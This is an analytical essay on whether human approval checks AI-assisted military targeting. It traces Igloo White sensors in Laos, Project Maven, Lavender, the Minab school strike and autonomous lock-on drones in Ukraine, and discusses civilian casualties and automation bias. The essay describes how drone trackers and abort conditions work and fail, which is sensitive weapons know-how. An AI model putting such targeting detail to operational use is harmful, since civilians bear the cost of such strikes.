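In January 1970 the Air Force tried sending sensor signals directly to controllers in the air. For ten days, OV-10 crews carried a portable receiver and worked out for themselves when trucks were passing. They detected 31 possible movements, and controllers investigated 15, nearly always through a night scope. They sighted 31 trucks and claimed 11 destroyed, according to *Sensors, Sensor-Related Devices and Special Uses* (1971), part of a later Air Force study. The crews used the sensors to decide where to look, but they still saw the trucks before anyone attacked.

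Task Force Alpha decided against fitting the receiver to the whole fleet. It estimated the cost at $300,000, which was small compared with the programme's other spending. Its more serious objection was that the same man had to log the signals and search the road through the scope. Later results with the receiver were unimpressive.

By July 1971 the centre had a new scheme that let officers call for a strike on a suspected truck park based only on sounds picked up by microphones. Until then, someone had examined the place from the air or in photographs before choosing where to bomb. Officers had used the new scheme only twice when the study was written, and the results were unknown.

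### Movement without identity

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* describes an early plan, soon dropped, to train pigeons carrying explosives to land on North Vietnamese trucks. One problem was that the pigeons could not tell a communist truck from any other. The sensors the Air Force used had the same limitation. A seismic sensor detected ground vibrations, and a microphone could show that they came from a truck, but neither could identify the driver.

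The problem was worse on footpaths. Aircraft scattered tiny explosive charges there so that a microphone would pick up the noise when they popped, but they popped whether a soldier or a villager stepped on them.

The Air Force used location to decide in advance who would count as the enemy. The American ambassador in Laos had to approve the position of each string of sensors. An unnamed American told the press in 1968 that the sensors were placed only where there were no friendly troops, so they would not cause Laotian soldiers to be bombed. Everyone then treated movement in those places as North Vietnamese. The free-fire areas of South Vietnam depended on the same kind of advance decision.

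The assumption was probably nearly always right for truck convoys at night, but it was weaker for people on foot. Nalty mentions hunters and farmers living in the mountains, and Laotians who worked as labourers on the trail.

Controllers in South Vietnam usually had troops near the target who could correct them, but the centre did not, and the jet crews had no friendly positions to look for. On a Flasher mission, the F-4 crew had only a target point and a time. They could refuse to drop because of an aircraft fault or a danger to themselves, but they had no evidence to question the target with.

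The centre had a partial check of its own because it could compare different kinds of sensor. In the spring of 1971, Task Force Alpha tested a device that picked up electrical pulses from petrol engines. When it signalled, a technician switched on a nearby microphone and heard trucks about half the time. Technicians who switched on microphones at random heard trucks only 6 per cent of the time. Lightning could also set off the engine detector, but it did not sound like a truck. Technicians could therefore use the microphone to check whether a truck was there, but neither sensor could show whether the ambassador's office was right about whose trucks used the road.

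Igloo White is a limited comparison for modern AI because its sensors recognized no images and its computer mostly sorted signals and projected a speed along a road. People decided which patterns were convoys, a judgement that trained software might make today. They were also looking for any truck on a supply route where few civilians were thought to drive. A system that flags a particular man, or the house where he sleeps, has to identify a person, which Igloo White never did. A false match in a city can kill a family, a graver result than the usual false alarm on the trail, which led to bombs falling on an empty road.

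### Fooling the sensors

The scientists who endorsed the system warned in 1966 that the enemy might trick the sensors. According to the best-known account of such tricks, in Paul Edwards's history of Cold War computing, *The Closed World*, the North Vietnamese used taped truck noises and bags of urine to draw bombs onto empty jungle.

The evidence in the Air Force's own histories is thinner. A North Vietnamese logistics general, Dinh Duc Thieu, said his men believed they could recognize an aircraft dropping sensors because it dived at a shallower angle and the object seemed to fall more slowly. Nalty writes that once they knew roughly where the sensors were, they could destroy, avoid or deceive them, "perhaps" by playing a recording of trucks. Nalty doesn't say when or where anyone did this.

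A recording could plausibly have fooled a microphone, much as the captured coding device in Cambodia fooled a controller. Imitating a convoy on a string of seismic sensors would have been much harder, because someone would have had to shake the ground beside several of them in the right order and at the right intervals. Urine could have worked only against a device that detects smells, and such devices were still being tested in March 1968.

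There is better evidence of tampering, though it is still indirect. Caine reports that some sensors went dead so abruptly that the Air Force thought the enemy was probably disabling them, and crews began dropping mines around them. But sensors also often failed without tampering. The early acoustic ones lasted an average of six or seven days instead of the expected ten.

The North Vietnamese don't seem to have tried to jam the sensors' signals. Bursts of interference did block the signals in 1970 and 1971, but Air Force investigators found that the bursts closely matched the times when American B-52s and their escorts were jamming enemy radar.

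Drivers could also defeat the system more easily by using another road. In April 1971, sensor strings covered only 3.5 per cent of the roads in Laos that trucks could use.

### Counting trucks

Seventh Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged about 46,000 trucks in four dry-season campaigns between 1968 and 1972. Controllers, gunship crews and others found most of them without help from sensors. For the first campaign, Caine says in one place that sensors helped to locate 15 per cent of the trucks struck, and in another that they contributed to about 25 per cent of those destroyed or damaged.

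The total is hard to believe. Caine puts the number of trucks in Laos during the first campaign at about 1,300, with 44 a day destroyed or damaged in April 1969. At that rate, the Air Force would have hit the equivalent of the whole fleet in a month. For the 1970–71 season, it claimed to have destroyed or damaged more than 19,000 trucks, although North Vietnam had acquired fewer than 6,000 a year from 1968 to 1970. The claims aren't impossible, since crews could hit the same truck twice and mechanics could repair damaged ones, but repairs would have to account for much of the difference.

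During six weeks of the 1969–70 season, reconnaissance jets flew at dawn over places where crews had reported hitting trucks. Their photographs confirmed only 7 of 103 claims, but the Air Force did not reduce its totals. Nalty offers several innocent explanations for the unconfirmed claims. The crews might have reported the wrong position, clouds sometimes delayed the flight by a day, and the North Vietnamese dragged wrecks into the jungle.

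North Vietnam ordered many more trucks in 1971, but Nalty thinks it was more likely preparing for losses to come than replacing heavy losses. Most of the Soviet trucks arrived at least six weeks before it invaded the South in March 1972. Analysts still disagreed about the whole campaign years later. Major General George Keegan, an intelligence chief at Seventh Air Force in 1968 and 1969, thought air power could stop perhaps 10 to 15 per cent of the enemy's supplies. Colonel Herman Gilster, a former operations analyst there, argued that the later campaigns had cut deliveries sharply.

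Often, nobody saw the results of strikes that crews made on instruments. By 14 January 1970, nobody had observed the outcome of 64 per cent of Flasher strikes. On the night of 11 January, crews made 23 attacks and reported four fires and one silenced gun. Photographs later showed 19 destroyed trucks, but no evidence linked them to those attacks. General Alton Slay doubted that anyone could prove "that we killed a single truck with the Commando Bolt operation".

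Unlike in South Vietnam, there were usually no friendly troops on the trail to search the area or report a mistake. The centre could listen for movement after the bombs fell, but a tremor might come from a surviving truck, burning ammunition or a delayed explosion. Task Force Alpha never counted such signals as confirmed damage.

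## Does human approval work as a check when software picks the target?

Human approval is a check on software only if the approver knows something about the target that the software did not supply. In the best-documented public cases, the approver seems to have had little such knowledge, or little time to use it. The evidence is thin, however, because armed forces seldom say which strikes involved AI.

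In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to analyze drone video with software, much as officers in Thailand had analyzed sensor signals from the Ho Chi Minh Trail. Maven has since become the main American system for finding and listing targets.

### From a camera feed to a list of targets

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that analysts in 2017 typically spent 16 hours a day watching drone video for small signs of a threat. He said Maven's engineers trained models to search the video and alert an analyst when something of interest appeared. At that stage, the software flagged objects and a person decided what they were.

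The programme then added a platform that brings drone video, radar, satellite images and text together on one screen. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that Google was the first technology partner but left in 2018 after protests, and the data company Palantir took over. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes Palantir's Maven Smart System as a single program in which staff plan strikes by clicking and dragging, completing in minutes work that would otherwise take hours or days. In the war with Iran that began in February 2026, the Pentagon relied on the system to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them, according to senior officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

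Models search the feeds for objects of interest, and the platform combines what they find with existing intelligence records. Staff turn the results into a list of proposed targets, and a commander approves the strikes. People can intervene when an analyst accepts a detection, when an officer vets the target, and when the commander approves the strike. A mistake has to get past all three checks, but the people making them may all be looking at the same screen. Stanley praises the system as a "single-pane-of-glass" for everyone from operators in the field to the President, with more than 50,000 users.

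Maven now also includes a large language model, Anthropic's Claude. American officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. But The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. The accounts may differ partly in wording, since a point of interest becomes a target once an officer accepts it.

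Stanley says that Maven and a companion data platform enabled American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks and cut targeting times "from days into seconds". Later in the same statement, Stanley says the time needed to synchronize targeting fell from weeks to hours. The two figures presumably measure different stages, but Stanley defines neither, so they don't show how long anyone spent considering a target.

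### Finding a reason to say no

A controller in Vietnam usually began with something on the ground, such as gunfire from a tree line or a path that villagers had stopped using. He then had to persuade other people to act on it.

An approver working with Maven starts near the end of that process, with the coordinates, the picture and perhaps a suggested weapon already on the screen. The formal requirement for approval hasn't changed, but the approver now only has to agree with what is shown. Rejecting the target takes a reason, which usually has to come from somewhere else.

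Examining the nomination more closely may not provide a check. Suppose a program flags men who often change phones and belong to certain messaging groups. An officer who opens a flagged man's file will see both features, as in every other flagged file, because the program used them to select the men. Seeing them adds no new information, even though it feels like confirmation. To learn anything new, the officer would have to find out something the program did not use, such as that the man repairs phones for a living.

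Pilots who can see the ground sometimes find their own reasons not to strike. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a 2010 mission in Afghanistan in which Houston Cantwell, later a brigadier general, was escorting an Army convoy. The convoy came under fire from four directions as it entered a town. The rules allowed Cantwell and his wingman, both in F-16s, to bomb the buildings the fire was coming from. They decided not to because the bombs would have destroyed the buildings next door and they could see that no vehicles were exploding. An AC-130 gunship dealt with the positions 15 minutes later. An approver with only a report of enemy fire and a set of coordinates would not have known that the fire was missing the vehicles.

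### Lavender and the 20-second review

The best-known allegation that approval was a formality concerns Lavender, the Israeli system that scores people in Gaza on how closely they resemble known militants. For *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a strike, and mainly checked that the target was a man.

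Checking the target's sex made some sense because the armed groups' fighters are men, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. An officer could recognize a woman's voice in a recording without relying on Lavender's score. But the check could not catch a man who was wrongly flagged. Suppose 10 of 100 people on a list are wrongly flagged and nine of the 10 are men. An officer who checks only for sex will catch one of the 10 mistakes, however careful he is, even if he has 20 minutes.

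Abraham's sources said the army approved general use of the lists after staff checked several hundred names by hand and found that 90 per cent were correct. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 were not militants, although the list is not a count of people whom Israel attacked. The rate may well not have held, because the number of names depended on the score the army required. Lowering that score adds people whom the software rates as less likely to be militants. For example, if the first 10,000 names include 1,000 mistakes and the next 10,000 include 3,000, the overall error rate doubles from 10 to 20 per cent without any change in the software.

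The Israeli army denies that it uses AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It says the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. If analysts really do this, using intelligence that did not go into the score, they provide the check that Abraham's sources say is missing.

In both accounts, a person approved the targets, but the accounts differ on what that person examined. Six anonymous officers can't show how common the 20-second review was. The army could settle much of the argument by releasing records of how long reviews took and how many names analysts rejected, but it has not done so.

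Both accounts must be consistent with the speed of the campaign. The Cipher Brief's *Futuristic Targeting is Already Here*, an opinion article that treats the speed as an achievement, cites reports in the *Jerusalem Post* that AI helped the army go from identifying 10 targets in ten days to identifying 100. Israeli forces struck more than 11,000 targets between 7 October and 2 November 2023, or about 400 a day. Before the war, analysts had spent several years compiling a list of Hamas targets. According to a *Washington Post* investigation cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the army exhausted that list and then used AI to keep up the pace of strikes. The later targets therefore could not have had years of human work behind them.

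### A van near Barisha

Outsiders know what Maven detected in only a few cases. One is the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. While American special forces attacked Baghdadi's compound, most of their surveillance was pointed at it. According to Shabibi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. These details became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

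Three men were in the vehicle. Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo were killed. The third, a 35-year-old father of five named Barakat, lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. He told the American broadcaster NPR that they had finished a day's work at an olive press and his friends were driving him home.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim. NPR reported that the military regarded the vehicle as hostile because the driver had kept going after helicopters fired warning shots. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review, but it never released the results.

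Maven correctly detected a vehicle on the road, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that the software identified the people inside or that anyone using it knew who they were. The sensors in Laos couldn't identify a vehicle's occupants either, but there the Air Force had chosen roads on which it expected only enemy trucks. The commander at Barisha had to decide quickly whether an unexpected vehicle threatened his soldiers, and he might have been right to worry.

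Warning shots could have given him separate evidence, because the driver's reaction did not depend on anything Maven had recorded. But that evidence was weak, because any driver who hears shooting in the dark may speed up, stop or turn around. Some controllers in Vietnam relied on similarly weak evidence when they treated running as proof that someone was Viet Cong.

The military first publicly connected Maven with particular strikes in February 2024, after it had bombed targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that computer vision had helped to find the threats. According to Airwars, the strikes in Iraq reportedly killed up to three civilians, and the Pentagon later admitted one death. Airwars identified the victim as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The admission does not show whether Maven's users picked the wrong target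 or the blast from a strike on the right one reached him.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Individual cases can't show whether Maven made strikes more or less dangerous overall. Airwars tried to find out by comparing the two years before Maven reached Somalia in December 2017 with the two years after. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the analysis, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for deaths per strike, which are calculated from the first two rows.

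| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled while strikes more than doubled, from 64 to 153. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for nearly two-thirds of the 54 additional deaths, and the rest reflects more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly nine of 64 to a little over 30 of 153, but with numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance.

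Maven may be part of the reason the number of strikes rose, since one of its aims was to find more targets faster. But the rules had also changed. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration relaxed those rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the risk from each one. Some took effect before December 2017, so the old rules did not apply in full throughout the "before" period.

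The counts are uncertain too. The US military has confirmed five deaths, while the two minimums in the table add up to 104 in four years. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a range of 91 to 167 for the whole campaign since 2007 when it includes only better-supported reports, so the newer analysis probably also counts weaker ones. Several countries carry out strikes in Somalia, and New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that a broad count may attribute other countries' strikes to the United States.

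Early versions of Maven made many mistakes. Manson writes that in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, the first models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy, and at times less than 10 per cent. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because engineers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of video from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars.

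The Intercept published the same analysis under the title *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. That title gets the order of events right, but until the Pentagon reveals which strikes used Maven, no one can separate its effect from that of the new rules. The figures give no sign that AI made strikes safer, which counts against a common claim about such systems. Palantir replied that its technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but offered no figures from Somalia.

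### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, while Iranian state media reported 182 dead. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

The school building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall had separated the building from the base by 2016. By 2018, commercial images showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The school had a website and was active on social media.

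American military records still listed the building as part of the base. An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. According to The Decoder, staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. Just Security, a law and policy site, reports that Central Command's officers then prepared the coordinates from the old record without checking it against current images.

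So the error had existed for years before any software suggested a target. Two weeks after the strike, officials told The New York Times that the cause looked like a common human error and was unlikely to be new technology. Semafor's sources also blamed people. In September, Bloomberg reported that people involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry attributed a larger role to Maven. The best available summary is EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

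| Claim | Who supports it | How firmly it is established |
|---|---|---|
| American missiles hit the school | The UN mission, and officials speaking to The New York Times | Well supported |
| Military records wrongly listed it as part of a base | Several news organizations, citing officials | Well supported |
| Maven included the site among its recommended targets | Bloomberg, citing people involved in the inquiry | Reported, with no official confirmation |
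| Some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much | The same people | Reported, with no official confirmation |
| A person made the final decision | The retired general David Petraeus, as a belief | Likely, but no record is public |
| AI was the main cause | Some headlines | Not shown |

One such headline is *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, from Erfan's (2026) partisan summary of Bloomberg's investigation. The article itself describes a combination of old intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. The March and September accounts are compatible, because people let the record go out of date and other people then relied on software that used it.

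According to Erfan's summary, some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying such deficiencies. Each side therefore had reason to think that keeping the record current was someone else's job. After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies.

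People had little time to check targets. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and staff spent minutes on lists that had taken hours in earlier wars. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site. More time would have helped only if the reviewer had looked beyond the old record. Semafor points out that anyone who did not compare recent satellite photographs with older ones had little reason to doubt that the area was a military target. The government has analysts who make such comparisons, but it's unclear whether anyone asked them to.

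The inquiry's findings reached Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent, and an official said the later delay was due to the number of failures that needed examining. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that the administration had not directly accepted blame by early July. Bloomberg reported on 15 October that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the November elections, and as of 23 October the Pentagon had not announced a release date.

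### What Congress has heard

Lawmakers have had trouble getting basic facts. On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used Maven to identify the school as a target, according to Air Force Times. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* found similar uncertainty among the members who oversee the armed forces. Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, said he was confident a human was in the loop. He was probably right, but a human was very likely in the loop at Minab as well.

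On 16 September 2026, witnesses told a congressional hearing that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, Oliverio reported. This appears to be the hearing announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a notice from the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body. The notice lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and an applied ethics centre at the University of Massachusetts Boston. It lists nobody from the Pentagon who could have described how an approver works. The commission put Abraham's article on Lavender into the record.

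### Experiments on changing people's minds

Even an approver who has separate evidence may abandon it when a machine disagrees. Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested this with a simulated drone in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures, each with a symbol marking the people in it as enemies or allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether its people had been marked as enemies or allies and decide whether to fire a missile.

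After the participants had chosen, a robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They did not know its answers were random, and they could change their minds. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers had first shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike.

In both experiments, people reversed their decision in most cases when the robot disagreed with them, and about two-thirds of the time in the larger one. Their initial decisions were right about 70 per cent of the time, but after hearing the robot's advice they did little better than chance. When the robot agreed, they became more confident, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right. It made no difference whether the robot was physically in the room or on a screen, and a more human-looking robot had only slightly more influence.

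The participants were members of the public who had only glimpsed a picture, and a trained officer with a map and a live video feed should be harder to sway. But the experiment was easier than an approver's job in one respect, because participants committed to an answer before the robot gave its own, while an approver sees the machine's answer first.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked who is most likely to defer. They had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, and varied how competent they said the adviser was. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

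If soldiers behave the same way, a short course on a targeting program could make an approver worse at catching its mistakes. Distrust can also do harm, since an approver who dismisses good warnings may leave troops exposed to attack. Neither experiment included professionals who had used the same system for months and seen its results, the group that matters most.

### How software could reduce harm

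People working without AI made terrible mistakes, so AI-assisted targeting should be compared with their actual record, not with a perfect reviewer. In Uruzgan in 2010, a program that kept the analysts' warning about children on everyone's screen might have prevented the strike, because no one could have toned the warning down before it reached the commander.

Palantir's Collateral Concern Check, described by Air & Space Forces Magazine, searches a circle around a proposed target for schools, hospitals, housing and other civilian sites. It always uses the military's global list of places not to attack, and commanders can add other data. A related Palantir program can look for civilians in video, photographs, social media and reports from aid workers, and the user accepts or rejects what it finds. No one has time to read all this for every target, so the program can find evidence that a manual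 review would miss.

The school at Minab had left the kind of traces that such a search could find. But the user decides which data to search, how far from the target to look and how often to repeat the check. Palantir's engineers also accept that the list of protected places can be out of date. If a commander had searched only sources that showed a naval base, the program would have reinforced the mistake.

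Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns to reduce civilian deaths, thinks AI could improve armies' records. She also sees a tension between its speed and the need to study who lives near a target. David Deptula, a retired general who supports the tools, recalls that some targets in Syria in 2015 took more than 45 days to approve. Better vetting could shorten such delays without more risk to civilians. However, Deptula would not use these tools in a war with China, when there might be tens of thousands of targets a day. He thinks the main targets there would be far from civilians. An unnamed defence official replied that speed greatly increases the risk to civilians.

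The argument for AI is strongest when commanders use the time it saves for further checks. In the first days of the Iran campaign, they seem to have used it mostly to carry out more strikes.

### Where the approver's evidence comes from

Tracing each piece of evidence to its source, whichever screen it appears on, helps in applying the shared-error test. An officer who uses Maven to open live video of a building gets new evidence, even though it arrives through the software. If Maven used the military's own database, an officer who leaves Maven to look the building up there is consulting the same record again, though the check may feel independent.

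By this test, the approval at Minab could hardly have caught the error. Evidence that the building was a school was available, some of it publicly online, but none seems to have reached the people who approved the strike. At Barisha, helicopter crews could watch the vehicle move, so they had their own evidence of where it was going but not of who was in it. Lavender fails the test for nearly every man on the list if the officers who spoke to Abraham are right, but it may pass if the army's account is right, depending on what the analysts consult.

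A bill that three House members introduced in July 2026 comes close to writing the test into law. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), it would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years. The school's entry in the target database was a non-AI source, so a commander could have met that requirement by confirming that Maven's recommendation matched it.

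Checking Maven's nominations also gets harder as the software improves. Each source Maven absorbs may help it avoid mistakes, but leaves the approver with one fewer source that Maven has not already used. Strikes can still become safer overall if Maven makes few enough mistakes. Using the earlier formula, suppose 10 per cent of nominations are wrong, and the approver cannot see half of those errors and misses a fifth of the rest. Then 6 per cent of strikes hit a wrong target. If better software makes nine-tenths of the errors invisible to the approver, it has to bring wrong nominations below about 6.5 per cent for strikes to become safer. The Pentagon could work out whether Maven has done that, but only if it records the nominations that people reject and investigates the strikes they approve.

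## What is left of the check when a person picks the target and software strikes it?

A drone operator does the forward air controller's job by marking the target with a box on a screen, and software takes the strike pilot's place. The software may hit the marked object more reliably than a person would, but it usually cannot tell that the operator marked the wrong object, or that a family has since walked up to the right one. To catch these problems, a person still has to be able to see the target late in the attack and call off the strike, but jamming tends to cut that person's link to the drone in the last few hundred metres.

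### How a drone finishes an attack alone

A first-person-view (FPV) drone carries a camera and an explosive charge, and its pilot steers by watching the video. The radio link often fails near the target, because jammers tend to be close to whatever they protect, and hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends. A drone that can't guide itself then usually misses.

With lock-on guidance, the operator flies the drone until the target is in view, places a box around it and confirms. The software stores the pattern inside the box, such as edges and patches of light and dark. Many times a second, it searches the next picture for the area that best matches, moves the box there, and steers to keep the box centred. As the target grows in the picture, the software updates the stored pattern. This happens on board, so jamming the radio does not interrupt it. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine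 Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets and Offering the Tech* (2026) reports that Ukrainian drones can lock onto vehicles or people for the final several hundred metres.

Some drones also carry a detector, which is software trained on many pictures to recognize objects such as trucks or tanks. The detector proposes targets and the operator confirms one. A Ukrainian soldier quoted in Martyshchenko's *«Знайшов – уразив»* ("Found it, hit it") called this great, because the operator might not even see a target that the AI has already drawn a box around from a kilometre away. But an operator who accepts a box around something he can't make out is approving the software's choice, much like an officer who approves a nomination from Maven.

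In both cases, a strong match by the software means only that the picture still looks like the stored truck, or like trucks in general. It doesn't show who owns the truck or who is in it.

Tracking itself can also fail. If the box slips slightly, the stored pattern picks up some of the background, and the software may end up following that instead of the target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes January 2024 footage of a Russian Lancet-3 drone that locked onto an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian pilot whose unit had tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was still "raw, unfinished tech" and coped badly with vehicles moving over uneven ground.

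Those complaints are partly out of date. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates large-scale use of AI guidance on FPV drones to 2025. In the spring of 2026, Ukraine began using similar guidance on fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones to attack supply convoys up to about 240 kilometres behind the contested zone. Civilians probably use many of the same roads, so harm to them is a greater concern there than in the trenches.

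Ukrainian industry makes tens of thousands of middle-strike drones a year. By 2025 it was also making 4.5 million FPV drones a year, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. These totals include drones without AI guidance. Russia also uses weapons that lock onto a target and keep going after losing contact with their operator, according to Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian investigation of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons.

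Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, estimates that the guidance raises drones' success rate in hitting targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes the estimate, which comes from Bondar's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report for the Washington think tank CSIS.

When drones hit what they are locked onto more often, they also hit more of the objects that operators chose by mistake. Suppose operators launch 1,000 drones and lock onto the wrong object 50 times. At a success rate of 15 per cent, drones hit seven or eight of those wrong objects. At 75 per cent they hit 37 or 38, which is five times the harm from the same number of launches. The share of hits that are mistakes is still 5 per cent, so an army that launched only enough drones to destroy the same number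 of targets as before would do no more harm.

A hit does not confirm what the target was. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* describes a pilot who struck "what appeared to be a Russian tank" about 20 kilometres away and said he could not have reached it without the AI guidance.

### What the strike pilot could do

An FPV pilot without lock-on guidance both finds the target and strikes it, so the software usually hasn't replaced a second person. It has taken control of the last few seconds of the flight, when the pilot might have changed their mind. The Vietnam comparison is still useful because it lists what someone in the shooter's position can do.

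A strike pilot could notice that the mark was wrong. Sabre 21, for example, could have objected if the American artillery base had appeared on the wrong side. Tracking software has only the box around the target, so if the operator locks onto an ambulance, software that works correctly will hit the ambulance.

Shooters also sometimes saw civilians and stopped, as a helicopter crew did in Uruzgan after the first missiles struck. A tracker treats everything outside the box around its target as background, including people who have just run into view.

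A pilot could also ask questions, as the F-15E crews did at Kunduz, which isn't possible for a drone without a communications link. Even with a link, designers would have to decide beforehand which observations should trigger a warning, and "this does not look like a battle" is hard to specify.

A pilot could choose not to drop his bombs, as Sabre 22 did when nobody answered his request for clearance. A drone can also break off an attack, but only under conditions that a programmer has written into its software.

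These abilities were limited in practice. Many strike pilots in Vietnam saw only smoke and trees, and the flight leader on 4 July 1972 bombed without clearance, which a properly tested machine would not do. While the link works, a drone operator often has a closer and longer view of the target than a pilot in a diving jet had, and may have a better chance to correct a mistake.

### Twenty seconds on a road

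Suppose an operator is flying a Ukrainian Hornet, a fixed-wing attack drone with a five-kilogram payload. StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2026) gives its cruising speed as 99 kilometres an hour, or 27.5 metres a second. The operator sees an army truck parked beside an empty road, checks it carefully and locks on from 550 metres away. At that moment, a bus travelling at 54 kilometres an hour is 300 metres from the truck, out of sight beyond a bend.

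| Seconds after lock-on | Drone's distance from the truck | Bus's distance from the truck | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 550 m | 300 m | The operator locks onto the truck |
| 8 | 330 m | 180 m | Jamming cuts the link and the operator's screen goes blank |
| 10 | 275 m | 150 m | The bus comes round the bend into the camera's view |
| 15 | About 140 m | 75 m | The tracker still has a good match with the truck |
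| 20 | 0 m | 0 m | The drone hits the truck as the bus draws level |

The camera pointed at the bus for ten seconds, but nobody was watching because the link was not working. With a working link, if the operator had taken three seconds to notice the bus and react, the drone would have turned away with more than 190 metres to go.

The operator made no mistake in this example. A second person reviewing the lock at the start would also have approved it, however good their evidence, because the truck was a lawful target on an empty road. The formula for shared errors covers only targets that are wrong when the designator picks them, and this one became wrong about halfway through the attack.

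A drone with a working link resembles a laser-guided bomb, which someone can still steer away from a bus. If the link drops, the drone becomes more like a JDAM. Long-range missiles can act alone for much longer. Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, imagines two F-35 pilots firing JASSM-ER cruise missiles under heavy jamming. The pilots then leave and have no further contact with the missiles, which refine their own aim points on the way.

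### Limits on a machine shooter

Designers can give a drone conditions for breaking off an attack. The table applies four common proposals to the bus.

| Limit | Condition for breaking off | Effect in the bus example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Too long since the link dropped | Saves the bus if the limit is under 12 seconds | Anything that changes within the limit |
| Geography | Drone or target leaves an area drawn on a map | None, because the truck stays where it is | Who is inside the area |
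| Abort link | An order from the operator | Saves the bus if the link still works | Anything the operator can't see or recognize |
| Confidence | The match becomes too weak | Probably none until the bus covers part of the truck | A clear view of the wrong object, or people beside the right one |

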